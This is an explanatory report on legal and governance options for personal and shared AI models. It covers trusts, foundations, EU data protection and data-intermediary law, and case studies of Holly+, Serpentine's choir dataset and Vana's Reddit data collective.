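If a company holds the model under a plain contract with Carys that forbids retraining without her consent, she can sue the company for breach. Damages would probably be small, because it is hard to put a price on letters that no longer sound like her. An injunction is more useful, and she has a good chance of getting one if she acts before the retraining, because English courts readily enforce a clear promise not to do something. A contract is also simple to set up, and the UK choirs that pooled recordings for a voice model chose a company as well.

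Under an English trust, Carys can sue the trustee for breach of trust. The court can stop the retraining, order the trustee to make good the loss or appoint a new trustee. But she must show that the trustee broke the terms of the deed or misused a power. If the deed lets the trustee retrain adapters at its discretion, a court will not overrule it just because Carys disagrees. She would do better with a separate trust of her own adapter and the rights that go with it, because an adult who is the only beneficiary and is entitled to all the trust property can end the trust and demand that property. If all the members shared a single trust, they would generally all have to agree to end it.

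With a Manx foundation, the main person who could sue would be the data enforcer, whom every data asset foundation must appoint to oversee it. Section 86(8) of the Bill gives the enforcer standing to bring proceedings, and Strandskov proposes that the enforcer could also issue stop directions, with penalties for a foundation that ignores them. Carys is in a weaker position because the foundation owns the registered asset, and she has no property right in it merely because the letters are hers. She could rely on any rights that the charter or the dedication instrument gives her, and on data protection law, which takes priority over the foundation's property right. If members want to control the enforcer, the charter should let them choose who it is, since otherwise the foundation chooses who oversees it.

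The wrongdoer may be an outside data centre that runs the adapters. Under a contract, Carys's company would have to sue the data centre, unless the company's agreement with the data centre also gives her rights. In a trust, the trustee would normally sue. If the trustee unreasonably refused, Carys could ask a court to let her bring the claim with the trustee joined as a party. A foundation could sue on its contract or its registered right.

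Ownership matters most when the holder becomes insolvent. If the holder had only a contract with Carys, Carys is left with an unsecured claim. If the holder is a trustee, the trustee's personal creditors can't reach whatever is validly held on trust. A foundation owns its assets, so its creditors can reach them. It could also borrow against them, because one aim of the Manx scheme is to let registered data serve as security for loans. In Strandskov's account, a lender could sell the asset after a default or license it to someone else, so a charter for personal models should forbid such loans.

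In all three cases, winning in court would not restore the old adapter unless somebody had kept a copy. The holder could retrain on Carys's letters alone, but the result might not write exactly as the old one did, and the base model may have changed by then. Whichever form the group chooses, the founding document should require the holder to save each version before retraining and give the member a copy.

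## European rules on acting for people over their data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Europe's main data protection law, has applied across the EU since 2018. It gives people rights over data about them, no matter who owns the file. A cooperative can use these rights on its members' behalf, but the rights work much better on stored data than on trained models.

Suppose Marta, who lives in Ghent, pays a company for an assistant. With her consent, the company trained an adapter on ten years of her private email, and the assistant keeps a memory store of facts about her. Marta asks her data cooperative to move the assistant to another provider.

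### What Marta can demand from the company

The right to data portability covers Marta's emails but probably not the adapter, which the company derived from them. The right applies when a company processes someone's data by automated means, with their consent or under a contract. That person can then get the data they provided in a machine-readable format, or have the company send it directly to another provider if that is technically feasible. Under guidance that EU regulators issued in 2017, "provided" data includes what a service observes, such as a search history, but not what the service derives from it.

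The right of access also covers conclusions the assistant has drawn about Marta, so she can get the contents of the memory store. She could argue that the adapter contains personal data too, and ask for a copy of the file. But the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a copy means a faithful and intelligible reproduction of the data. Nobody can read millions of weights, so the company could probably comply by telling her in plain text what it holds about her.

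Marta can have the adapter erased more easily than she can take it with her. She can withdraw her consent at any time, and the company must then erase her data unless it has another legal ground for keeping it. If the adapter counts as her personal data, the company must erase that too. The cooperative should therefore collect everything it needs before it asks for erasure.

The right to object is less useful here, because it doesn't apply to processing under consent or a contract. She could object if the company also used her email to improve its base model and justified this by its own "legitimate interests", another legal ground under the GDPR. The company would then have to stop unless it could show compelling reasons that outweighed hers.

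In practice, the cooperative would move the emails and the memory store, and the new provider would train a new adapter, which it would have to do anyway unless both providers used the same base model.

### Acting under a mandate

Marta can authorise the cooperative to make these requests for her. National law on agency governs the mandate, and the company may ask for proof of it. The *Data Governance Act* (2022), a European Union law on data sharing, provides for intermediaries that help people give and withdraw consent and use their rights of access, correction, erasure, restriction and portability. The Act doesn't list the right to object, but the rights it lists are only examples.

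The GDPR has stricter rules on who can represent Marta if the company refuses. She can mandate a body to complain to a regulator or go to court for her, but it must be a non-profit, have public-interest objectives in its statutes, and be active in data protection. It can claim compensation for her only where national law allows. A cooperative that pays dividends might not qualify, and would then need a partner such as noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation.

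Uber drivers have used organised access requests to defend their rights as workers, as Turki notes in *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026). In 2023 a Dutch appeal court ordered Uber to tell several drivers more about automated decisions that affected them. The non-profit Worker Info Exchange supported the case.

Marta can let the cooperative exercise her data rights for her, but the Data Governance Act describes them as personal rights that she cannot waive. Otherwise, companies would put a waiver in their standard terms and most customers would accept it without reading it. The rule also protects Marta from the cooperative, since she can cancel its mandate and exercise the same rights against it, even if she voted for bylaws that forbade this. But the cooperative can't promise a buyer that members' personal data will stay available for five years, because any member who has consented can withdraw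 that consent.

### When a trained model contains personal data

Marta's right to have the adapter deleted or corrected depends on whether its weights contain personal data. Under *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, regulators decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. To qualify, the likelihood that somebody could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood that queries could bring out such data, intentionally or not. Regulators have to consider every means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

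Marta's adapter would almost certainly fail this test. The Board says, as an example, that a model fine-tuned on recordings of someone's voice to imitate them cannot be anonymous. An adapter that writes like Marta is very similar, and it might also correctly complete a sentence about a friend's illness.

Whether data is anonymous can also depend on who holds it. The draft guidelines that the Board adopted in July 2026 take this approach, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). A data centre that stores an encrypted adapter without the key might hold anonymous data, even though the same adapter is personal data for the cooperative that has the key.

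If a company trained a model unlawfully, regulators can fine it or order it to erase the data concerned. Fox Rothschild's *What happens if an AI model is developed with unlawfully processed personal data* (2024) explains that they can also order it to erase the model if that is proportionate, which depends on factors such as whether the company could retrain it. An order to delete Marta's adapter would be easy to justify, since it affects one customer and a replacement is cheap. Deleting a base model that millions of people use because it was trained on her email would be much harder to justify. She could more realistically expect the company to filter the model's answers or leave her email out of the next training run.

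Errors are hard to correct even in an adapter. The company can edit a wrong entry in the memory store, but no single weight contains the false information that Marta is married. A report published by the EDPB describes a method that divides the training data into shards and limits each item's influence to its own shard. When someone asks for a deletion or correction, the developer retrains only on the affected shard. For one person's adapter, it may be simpler to retrain all of it on corrected data. The holder can do that only if it has kept the emails, so Marta has a reason not to ask it to delete them.

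If the old company agreed to hand over the adapter, the new provider would have to check how the company had trained it. The EDPB expects a second user of a model that contains personal data to look into where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a breach.

### What Marta's correspondents can claim

Marta's consent does not cover the people who wrote to her, such as Jonas, an old friend who sent her long emails about his divorce and depression. The EDPB calls his data "third-party data", meaning personal data that an organisation got from someone other than the person it describes.

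If Marta had trained the adapter on her own laptop for private use, the GDPR's exemption for household activities would have covered her. The exemption doesn't cover a company or cooperative that trains it for her, so Jonas has rights against the cooperative that he wouldn't have had against Marta. He can ask what data it holds about him, object to its use of that data and, in some circumstances, have the data erased.

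The cooperative also needs a legal ground for using Jonas's emails, most likely legitimate interests. It has to identify a lawful and specific interest, then show that no less intrusive way to pursue it exists and that Jonas's interests do not override it. His reasonable expectations count in this last step. He would expect Marta to keep and search his emails, but probably not to let an organisation train a model on them. The cooperative could strengthen its case by training only on the messages Marta wrote, with quoted text removed. This would still teach the adapter her style, but her messages also mention Jonas.

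His depression causes a harder problem, because the GDPR prohibits processing health data and other sensitive data, such as religious beliefs or trade union membership, unless a specific exception applies. In a 2023 case about Meta, which the EDPB cites, the Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. Almost any ten-year mailbox will contain such an item, and the cooperative could hardly get explicit consent from every correspondent. On a strict reading, it couldn't lawfully take the mailbox unfiltered. A program on Marta's own computer could remove sensitive messages first, though it would miss some.

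Jonas's rights also limit the transfer itself. Under the 2017 guidance, a transferred mailbox may contain other people's data, but the new provider should use that data only for the person who asked for the transfer. The provider could search Jonas's emails on Marta's behalf, but adding them to a training set for all its members would go beyond what the guidance allows.

### Whether a data cooperative may train or run a model

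The Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, legally defines data cooperatives. It regulates data intermediation services, which aim to set up commercial relationships between people who have data and those who want to use it. A data cooperative's members must be individuals, one-person businesses or small and medium-sized companies. Its main aims must be to help members exercise their rights, to let them discuss how others should use their data, and to negotiate terms for them before they consent.

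A data cooperative of this kind must notify a national authority before it starts and act in its members' best interests when it helps them exercise their rights. It must also make arrangements so that members can exercise those rights if it becomes insolvent.

In return, the intermediary has to be neutral. Article 12(a) of the Act forbids it to use the data "for purposes other than to put them at the disposal of data users". To avoid conflicts of interest, it must also run the intermediation service through a legal person separate from its other activities.

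The cooperative can therefore do most of what Marta asked. It can request her emails and memory store, keep them temporarily, convert them to another format and pass them to the new provider. But it cannot train a model on members' emails for its own use.

Whether the cooperative may train an adapter just for Marta is less clear, because an intermediary may offer extra tools at a member's explicit request. However, these tools must be for "facilitating the exchange of data", and the examples given are modest ones such as storage, conversion and anonymisation. An adapter that drafts Marta's emails doesn't help anyone exchange data, so the cooperative probably can't train or run it. A court might read the rule more broadly, but a cooperative would be unwise to rely on that.

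The members could instead set up a second organisation to train and run the adapters, and the cooperative would negotiate with it as with any other data user. The Act leaves room for this. It forbids an intermediary from basing its prices on whether a customer also uses a related organisation's services, and its recitals mention AI among those services. But the members would have to pay for and supervise two organisations, and the duty to act in their best interests would apply only to the cooperative, which wouldn't control the model. They should write an equivalent duty into the second organisation's constitution.

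A cooperative that never deals with outside data users would probably fall outside the definition of data intermediation. It could then train and run models itself, subject to the GDPR, but the Act would not require it to act in Marta's best interests. The Act therefore gives members less protection if their cooperative runs the model than if it only negotiates for them.

Being a recognised intermediary would not settle Jonas's claims either. The Act creates no new legal basis for processing personal data, and data protection law prevails if the two conflict.

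### Low take-up and the Digital Omnibus

Only 27 intermediaries of all kinds had registered under the scheme, against the 100 to 150 expected, according to *Data Intermediation Services*, a guide from the web analytics company SealMetrics. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, concluded that the compulsory regime was too burdensome. That is plausible, but the neutrality rule may matter as much, because it stops intermediaries from earning money by building anything with the data.

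In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend several digital laws. It would make registration voluntary and allow only registered providers to use the label "data intermediation services provider recognised in the Union", according to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus proposal*. SealMetrics reports that the package would also drop the requirement for a separate legal entity.

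Marta's cooperative could then stay unregistered and train adapters itself, but its members would need bylaws to replace the statutory duties. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects in *The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis* that the change would weaken the link between the label and enforceable safeguards.

Another proposed amendment would let a company refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. This could make collective requests riskier, because a hostile company could argue that wanting a better assistant, as Marta does, or evidence about pay, as a union may, is abuse. Turki reports a European Trade Union Institute study that found the Omnibus would weaken workers' data rights.

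None of this is law yet. The member states' governments agreed their position on October 21, 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (2026), they rejected the Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data but would let AI developers train on sensitive data under new safeguards. That might make it easier for Marta's cooperative to use a mailbox that mentions Jonas's depression. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) criticises the governments' position for weakening data protection to make more personal data available for AI training.

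In June the European Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees produced a joint draft that adds rules on data intermediation and largely preserves people's GDPR rights, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The European Parliament (2026) also published a draft opinion for the legal affairs committee that is meant to preserve intermediaries' neutrality. In late October the full Parliament had not yet agreed on a position, which it had to do before final negotiations could begin. National leaders had asked for a deal by the end of 2026.

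### Viljoen's objection to individual ownership

Jonas can use the GDPR because the emails identify him. The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen argued in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) that individual claims miss much of what matters about data. Companies value data largely because it shows how people resemble one another, so what they learn from one person affects how they treat others. In one hypothetical case, the police use a photo of one person's tattoo to help classify someone else with a similar tattoo as a gang member. The second person never shared anything, and would not be helped if the first person owned the photo.

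A cooperative could cause the same kind of harm. Suppose its members license their email to a firm building a model that predicts from people's writing who is about to resign. An employer then uses the model on Lena, who has never written to any of the members. The members all consented and received a fair price, and the model may reveal nothing about them. Lena may have a complaint against her employer, but she had no say in whether the members licensed their email.

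Viljoen concludes that neither paying people for their data nor giving them more individual control is enough, and favours democratic institutions that weigh the interests of everyone affected. A data cooperative is democratic only for its members. Under the Data Governance Act, cooperatives are meant to settle disagreements among members over data that relates to several of them, which leaves out Jonas and Lena because they aren't members. If the cooperative earns licence fees, its members also have a financial reason to ignore them.

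Viljoen's argument is strongest for shared models and for data that a group licenses to others. Marta's own adapter mainly affects people who write to her. Individual rights have an advantage for these people, because Jonas, for example, can object without first winning a vote. Lena has no such right over the members' email, so she would need some other protection, such as a licence that forbids using the model to profile employees.

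## Two voice-model experiments: Holly+ and the UK choirs

A licence that forbids certain uses, like the one that might protect Lena, only works if somebody has the right to refuse those uses and can enforce the refusal. Holly Herndon, an American composer based in Berlin, and her partner Mat Dryhurst, an artist and technologist, created two music projects that tried to give a group some of that power over AI voice models. In 2021 Herndon offered a DAO shared control of Holly+, a model of her own voice. In 2024 the couple recorded 15 British choirs to train choral models, and the London gallery Serpentine, which commissioned the work, set out to give the singers a say in what happened to the recordings.

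Holly+ imitates one person's voice, but nearly everyone who votes on it is someone else. The choristers' models are made from recordings of their own singing, but they blend hundreds of voices.

### How Holly+ divided the rights

Holly+ began as a free website where visitors could upload up to five minutes of music and download a version in Herndon's processed voice, with the pitches and rhythms of the original. Never Before Heard Sounds, a machine-learning start-up, had trained the model on several hours of Herndon's isolated vocals and ran it on its own servers. Voctro Labs, a Barcelona company, later helped build a version that works live. Herndon recalls in Scientific American's *This musician built an AI clone of her voice* that she had to leave the room when Dryhurst, who is British, tried the live version and she heard her own voice with a British accent.

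At the launch, Herndon promised in *Holly+* to share decisions and profits with a DAO whose members would hold VOICE tokens as voting shares. She planned to give the tokens to collectors of her art, friends and family of the project, and artists invited to work with the voice. Giving tokens away reduces the risk of capture by large holders, which Fortune (2026) describes as common in DAOs. But according to The Fader's *Holly Herndon on the power of machine learning* (2021), Herndon and Dryhurst, who made the model, selected the members.

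The token holders' main job was to decide which works counted as official. An artist who made a song with Holly+ could submit it to the DAO. If the members approved, the DAO would mint an NFT, a blockchain token that records who owns an item, and put it up for auction. Members could also vote on which new tools to build and, once the DAO had a legal entity, on commercial licences for the voice.

The artist would get 50 percent of the profits, the DAO 40 percent and Herndon 10 percent. If the buyer resold the NFT for $1,000, the same three parties would divide a 10 percent royalty of $100, and Herndon would get $10.

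According to the launch statement, the 40 percent would go to the members. But under the auction site's rules, set out in Holly+ DAO's *Welcome to the Holly+ Zora Auction House!*, it went to the DAO's treasury to pay for new tools. Members could vote on the spending but got no dividend. Herndon expected the members' financial interest to make them careful, arguing that they would reject bad art because it would dilute the value of the voice. But with the money going to the treasury, a member stood to gain mainly if the tokens became more valuable.

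An artist whose work the DAO rejected lost little. Holly+ DAO told artists that they could release anything they submitted on an album or a streaming service, and that crediting Holly+ was optional. Those whose work was rejected only missed out on an NFT, a share of an auction and the official mark. STARTS Prize's *Holly+*, the project's entry for a European art and technology award, explains that the mark let anyone trace an approved work back to the DAO, so if somebody made Herndon's voice sing something offensive, she could point out that the DAO had never approved it.

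The DAO therefore controlled an endorsement, but not the model, which ran on the start-up's servers, or what people did with the songs they generated.

Herndon had an economic reason for being so permissive. She had adopted the theorist McKenzie Wark's idea that the more widely people see or hear a work, the more its certified original is worth. Free use of the voice would then advertise a small number of official works. The idea may suit an experimental musician who wants to be copied, but it doesn't help someone who wants to keep a model of herself private.

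### What Herndon kept

Herndon kept more control than the language of shared ownership implied. For her lifetime, she reserved the exclusive right to use her physical voice however she wanted. She also kept the rights in the voice model until her death, according to Water & Music's *Music DAO Deep Dives, Pt. 10*. Almost two years after the launch, she told Orozco in *A Q&A with Holly Herndon* about a further protection that the launch statement had not mentioned: "I have a veto that I may never use". That wording suggests she had not used it by then.

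American law also gave Herndon some protection. Nobody can copyright a voice, but courts have stopped advertisers from imitating famous ones. In 1988 Bette Midler won a case against Ford, which had hired one of her backing singers to imitate her in a commercial. Tom Waits won a similar case in 1992 against the snack company Frito-Lay, although the song in its radio advert was not one of his. Herndon cited both cases. But these claims belong to the singer, so token holders could bring one only if Herndon had transferred the necessary rights to them or their company.

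The largest transfer was meant to happen after Herndon's death. She said that she would feel more comfortable leaving the model to a DAO of stewards than to someone who knew her work less well, and pointed out that some family estates try to maximize short-term income from a musician's catalogue. This plan is more interesting than the auctions because Herndon will not be there to use her veto. But a statement of intention on a website doesn't bind an estate, so she would need either a will or a contract that takes effect at her death, as well as a legal entity to receive the rights.

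### What the DAO decided

Eight months after the launch, the DAO was still closed to the public, and its members had only voted with emoji in a chat server on "small things such as how to structure the first NFT sale", as Dryhurst told Water & Music. A company, the Holly+ LLC, existed by then, but the founders had not yet set up the blockchain voting system they had announced or decided how tokens would reward members.

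Dryhurst said this caution was deliberate, because a mistake would damage Herndon's voice and reputation. The project was also short of money. The first sale had raised 15 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, barely enough to mint the tokens and pay a part-time administrator.

The founders put the first two Holly+ NFTs up for auction, one representing a machine-learning model of Herndon's speaking voice and the other a model of her raw singing voice. The speaking-voice NFT sold, but the singing-voice NFT had not reached its reserve price of 15 ether. Like a token for an adapter, neither NFT gives its owner control over copies of the model file.

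By the time the project entered the 2022 STARTS Prize, which it won, it had sold 70 works, and hundreds of people had a part in its governance. The sales figure is the closest available substitute for a count of the works the DAO approved. Neither Herndon nor the DAO seems to have published a tally of votes or, more importantly, the number of works members rejected. Dryhurst expected governance mainly to weed out "obviously bad-natured usages of the voice". Without the number of rejections, outsiders can't tell whether it did that or whether members approved nearly everything, which would make the DAO a sales channel with a friendly audience.

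Herndon said in the Orozco interview that the DAO had let her try an arrangement that would have cost too much to run by hand. She was happy with the first experiment, but thought it was too early to tell whether the structure suited the job.

The DAO has shown little public sign of activity since. In an interview with Scientific American during a Berlin exhibition that closed in January 2026, Herndon described Holly+ as a project "we did" around 2021, and the published interview does not mention the DAO. In *Holly Herndon & Mat Dryhurst on Artificial Psychedelia* (Bauman, 2025), Dryhurst spoke of the Holly+ contract as something that other people might or might not reuse. None of this proves that the DAO has dissolved, but it doesn't seem to make decisions about a voice regularly.

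### Recording the choirs

For *The Call*, an exhibition at Serpentine from October 4, 2024 to February 2, 2025, Herndon and Dryhurst wrote a songbook designed to produce good training data. They then drove around the UK recording community choirs, from Carnoustie in Scotland to Penarth in Wales. The dataset contains 483 recordings, about 240 gigabytes at full quality. They trained the models with IRCAM, a French music research institute, and had help from researchers at the AI company Stability AI.

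At each session, eight soloists with headset microphones stood in a circle, with the rest of the choir around them. Four more microphones picked up everybody. If a soloist later wanted her voice removed, a developer could leave out her track, but the other microphones would still have caught some of her voice. A singer in the outer ring has no track of her own, so removing her means discarding every take she sang in.

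Serpentine hired a data steward, Jennifer Ding of the Alan Turing Institute, as the choirs' main point of contact. Ding held open meetings on Zoom to explain how a developer turns recordings into a model and to find out which steps the choristers wanted more information about or control over. *My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice* (Ding, Jäger et al., 2024) describes the steward as independent. But Ding co-led the experiment and wrote the paper with Serpentine staff, so its account of how well the experiment worked comes from the people who designed it.

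### What the choristers wanted

After the meetings the team sent out a survey. In its introduction, they told the choristers that their recordings would be used to train a model for the exhibition, without putting this to a vote, and asked how they wanted others to use the recordings and how they would like to make decisions about them.

Ding and colleagues write that the survey received "over 100 responses from each of the 15 choirs". That would mean more than 1,500 responses, but they describe the whole project as involving hundreds of choristers. It is much more likely that the survey received a little over 100 responses in total, in which case each percentage point represents about one person.

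Only 4 percent of the choristers surveyed were uncomfortable with Herndon and Dryhurst training a model on the recordings, but over 25 percent were uncomfortable with people outside the project doing so. Ding and colleagues conclude that a single choice to opt in or out doesn't capture singers' concerns about who will use their voices and why. That seems right. They also take the result as a sign that openness about data practices reduces distrust, but the survey can't separate the effect of openness from that of familiarity, because the choristers had met the two artists and sung their music, while the outside users were hypothetical strangers.

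Of the singers, 92 percent wanted credit for their choir, but only 34 percent wanted individual credit. Many disliked hearing their singing described as "data", which choristers called "dehumanising" and "disembodied", though some also found the idea exciting.

The team then used Polis, an online tool in which people vote agree, disagree or pass on short statements. Polis groups voters who answer alike. The poll started with 20 statements about possible users and uses, and participants could add their own. Only 37 people voted, casting 700 votes in total, or about 19 each.

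These 37 voters fell into three groups. One was relaxed about sharing and reusing the dataset and the models, while the other two opposed public release and commercial use. Still, 90 percent of voters, or about 33 people, agreed to share the dataset with users who comply with the licence terms, which had not yet been settled. Around 80 percent, or 30 people, were interested in sharing it non-commercially if users credited the choirs and shared their own work under the same terms.

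Ding and colleagues concluded that a standard Creative Commons licence with those conditions would be a good fit. The poll is useful for drafting a licence because it identified terms that both cautious and relaxed singers could accept. But it is a weak mandate for binding hundreds of people. Voting was anonymous and averaged two or three voters per choir, so some choirs may have had no voters.

### Three legal instruments and a "trust"

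Lawyers turned these preferences into three instruments.

The first is a company that acts as a "trusted data intermediary" between the singers and anyone who wants the recordings. Ding and colleagues call it Serpentine LLC, but Serpentine Arts Technologies' *Dataset Card for UK Choral AI Dataset* lists SG Commerce Limited. The company signs contracts, licenses the dataset to users and is responsible for enforcing the terms.

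The company gets the rights it licenses from its Performance Rights Agreement with the choristers. In UK law, a performer can object if someone records her live performance or copies the recording without her consent, even if somebody else wrote the music. A single chorister's right is inconvenient for a developer but isn't worth much to the chorister on its own. The agreement combines the choristers' rights and sets common terms on who may use the recordings, what they may use them for, how securely they must keep them, and how they must handle credit and payment.

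Lastly, the soloists, whose voices are identifiable, can use a Data Rights Mandate to authorise the company to exercise their rights under the UK GDPR. At eight soloists per choir, this could apply to about 120 people. The other singers are harder to identify in a recording, so they rely on the performance agreement.

The mandate is awkward because the intermediary, Serpentine, also licenses the dataset. Serpentine can represent a soloist well when she asks an outside developer to erase her voice, but if she wants Serpentine itself to erase it, her representative is the organisation she is complaining about. She would then do better to write to Serpentine herself or appoint someone else.

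Serpentine Arts Technologies' *Choral Data 'Trust' Experiment White Paper* (2025) puts the word "trust" in quotation marks, most likely because the arrangement is not a legal trust. No trustee holds property for the singers. They have contracts with a company, which doesn't automatically owe them a trustee's loyalty. The paper's subtitle accordingly describes a "Trusted Data Intermediary". *Pioneering a Trusted Data Intermediary for AI Model Training*, by Future Art Ecosystems, the Serpentine initiative behind the scheme, lists legal constraints and participatory decision-making as particular challenges.

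### The 2025 licence and the trained models

Serpentine (2025) issued its own licence for the dataset in January 2025, with stricter terms than the Creative Commons licence the poll pointed to. Users may train models for non-commercial art, research, education or private purposes. They may not pass the dataset on or extract a soloist's recordings from it, and they must store the dataset in the UK or a country whose data protection the UK accepts as adequate. Serpentine can revoke the licence. The two cautious groups in the poll got much of what they wanted, so the consultation seems to have influenced the result.

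Commercial use is still possible, but a company must write to Serpentine, which "may either grant or withhold such permission" and may attach conditions. The licence does not require Serpentine to ask the choirs first, and Ding and colleagues' account of the performance agreement describes no binding vote on later requests. Singers who said in the poll that they opposed all commercial use depend on the agreement's list of permitted uses and on Serpentine's judgment.

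The licence also covers models that other people train, even those trained only partly on the choir dataset. Anyone who publishes such a model must do so under a Creative Commons licence that requires credit, forbids commercial use and applies the same terms to adapted versions. That should deter most companies that sell music generators. Users must also follow a code of conduct for both the dataset and the models, although version 1.0 of the licence has a placeholder where the code's web address should be.

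These terms give Serpentine much less control over a model than over the recordings. When a dataset licence ends, the user must immediately delete every copy of the dataset, but the licence does not require them to delete models already trained on it. They lose Serpentine's permission to use those models, but the licence does not limit uses that would be lawful without permission. Whether they have to stop using the models would therefore depend on whether running a model trained on a recording requires the performers' consent, which a court might have to decide.

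Publishing a model weakens the singers' control further. Serpentine can revoke its own licence, but it requires published models to carry a Creative Commons licence, which is irrevocable. Once a developer has released a model on those terms, anyone who follows them can keep using it, even if every singer has changed their mind.

The exhibition's own models came before this licence. IRCAM and the artists had trained them by the autumn of 2024. The Polis vote asked about a wider release of the initial model, and Ding and colleagues planned to use the results when negotiating with the developers over how to release it. So the choristers were consulted about the model's release and had some influence on the terms for later models. They did not gain the power to decide how a model should sound, require retraining or have it switched off. Serpentine's *Holly Herndon & Mat Dryhurst* describes the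 experiment as allowing "the distribution of power" between contributors and the people who use the models. That is a fair description of the choristers' control over the recordings, but it overstates their control over the models.

A stronger arrangement was feasible. The dataset's annotations mark which takes trained the IRCAM model, so a developer could find everything a particular choir contributed and train a new version without it. An agreement could have given each choir the right to demand this retraining at intervals, at the developer's expense.

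By about May 2025, Serpentine had released only part of the dataset. According to Serpentine Arts Technologies, a 5.81-gigabyte preview in compressed audio was available on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, to people who logged in and shared their contact details. The preview is a little under a quarter the size of the complete compressed version. Neither that version nor the full-quality one was available yet. The page listed 21 downloads in the previous month. With so few users, there may not yet have been anyone Serpentine had to refuse. Nobody knows how it would treat a company that offered the choirs a large fee.

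### Refusing a supermarket

Suppose a supermarket wants a Christmas advert in Herndon's voice and makes one with the free Holly+ tool. The DAO's members could refuse to approve it, but they couldn't stop the broadcast. In the United States, Herndon could object, relying on the Midler and Waits cases. The supermarket would reply that she told people in her launch statement that they were free to use the results as they saw fit. That would make her case harder, but she might still win because the same statement reserved commercial rights to the model's owners and stewards. In the UK, which has no general right in one's voice, she would probably have to show that the advert misled people into thinking she had endorsed the supermarket.

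If the supermarket wants a choir instead, it needs the recordings or a model trained on them. The company behind the choral dataset can refuse to license the recordings, and its refusal has practical effect because it holds the files and can take a licensee to court. An individual chorister can't veto the company's decision. She can sue for breach if the company allows advertising that the Performance Rights Agreement rules out, but if the agreement permits advertising, she has to persuade the company to refuse.

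The supermarket might instead download a choral model that a university has published under the required Creative Commons licence. Using the model in an advert would break the licence's ban on commercial use, but the university would normally have to enforce that ban because it granted the licence. Serpentine's contract is with the university, not the supermarket. To protect the singers properly, the dataset licence should require anyone who publishes a model to act against commercial users, or let Serpentine do so in their place.

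Acting together, the choristers may be able to end every licence for their recordings at once and oblige all users to delete the data. The dataset licence ends automatically if Serpentine loses the right to grant it, and that right comes largely from the performers, so the singers would have this power if enough of them could cancel the Performance Rights Agreement. How easily they can cancel therefore matters more than any of the survey results, and a group copying this model should settle the cancellation terms first.

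Herndon and Dryhurst's next choral project, *Starmirror*, opened at the KW Institute for Contemporary Art in Berlin in 2025 and invited the public to sing for a model. Dryhurst told Bauman that the basic rule was that anyone who doesn't feel good about being recorded should not open their mouth. This rule is much simpler than a survey and three legal instruments, but it gives singers no way to object to uses devised after the recording.

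## Pooling personal data to train a shared model: Vana and the First International Data Union

Vana, a blockchain network that began as a class project at MIT, set out to let people keep deciding how their data is used after they contribute it, whereas singers at *Starmirror* could decide only once, before the recording. Vana's users pool copies of their data from sites such as Reddit and vote on who may train AI models on it. In February 2024, Google agreed to pay Reddit $60 million for access to users' posts for AI training, but the people who wrote the posts had no part in the deal, as Winn points out in *Vana is letting users own a piece of the AI models* (MIT News, April 2025).

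### From an export file to a vote

To join, a person asks a platform for a copy of their data. They upload the encrypted file to Vana and choose a data collective, a DAO that pools one kind of data, such as Reddit posts or sleep records. Software then scores the file. According to the venture capital firm SCB 10X, the score reflects the account's age and the amount of data, and a language model also checks quality. The collective pays for the data in its own tokens, which give holders votes.

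When a developer wants to train on the pool, the token holders vote on the terms. The developer should never receive the raw files. Training can take place inside secure hardware or by federated learning, in which the developer sends a copy of the model to each place that holds data, trains it there and collects only the changes to the weights. Flower Labs (2025), which makes federated learning software, thought its tools could already fine-tune language models on Vana's pools. It listed remaining difficulties, including inconsistent data, since members upload everything themselves.

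Winn also describes a bigger promise, that contributors would own the finished model in proportion to how much their data helped to train it and would earn something each time anyone used it. The tokens can't measure how much each person's data helped, because a collective issues them when people upload their data, before anyone has trained a model. The Reddit collective distributed its tokens by karma, the score users build up when others vote for their posts, but a popular post isn't necessarily good training data.

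### What the Reddit collective decided

r/datadao, a collective for Reddit users, was the first on Vana, according to The Block's *Paradigm-backed startup Vana launches DAO letting Reddit users control their personal data*. Vana suggested that members could start their own Reddit with the data, rent the data to AI companies, or delete it if Reddit agreed to pay.

About 141,000 people expressed interest, but only 21,000 had uploaded data by the time rDataDAO published *Tokenomics*, its account of its tokens. They shared 20 million of the 30 million tokens. Winn writes that more than 140,000 people contributed their data, but that figure probably includes everyone who expressed interest.

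The collective planned to release a Reddit language model, jointly owned by its users, in the third quarter of 2024, according to the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive. Former Google engineers had already built a first version, and the company ORA would run the model and sell tokens in the model to the public. The release seems to have been delayed. Zerion's *RData Price (RDAT)*, an undated listing of the collective's token, still lists the model as due "in the coming weeks". The collective does not seem to have published the model's size or any test results.

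An unsigned draft, also called *Tokenomics*, suggests what owning the model might have meant. Half of the model's tokens would go on public sale, for up to $5 million, and 30 percent would go to the collective's treasury. Contributors would receive none directly unless the collective voted to distribute the treasury's tokens, although the 100 largest holders of the collective's existing token could buy some early. The author planned to "hype this up" to raise the existing token's price. The draft's shares add up to 140 percent, so nobody can have adopted it as written, and it is weak evidence of what the collective intended.

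In October 2024, the collective voted by 1.33 million tokens to 45,000 to move to Vana's main network, according to rDataDAO's *Approval for Migration to VANA Mainnet* (2024). The more important vote came in April 2025, on rDataDAO's *Approve Data License Sale to Flower AI (VRC-15 Compliant)*. The proposal would give Flower a revocable licence to train a new model on part of the dataset, for a limited time and purpose. It included no price and left contributors' rewards to a separate vote. After two days, holders of 4.51 million tokens had approved it and holders of 28,820 had rejected it.

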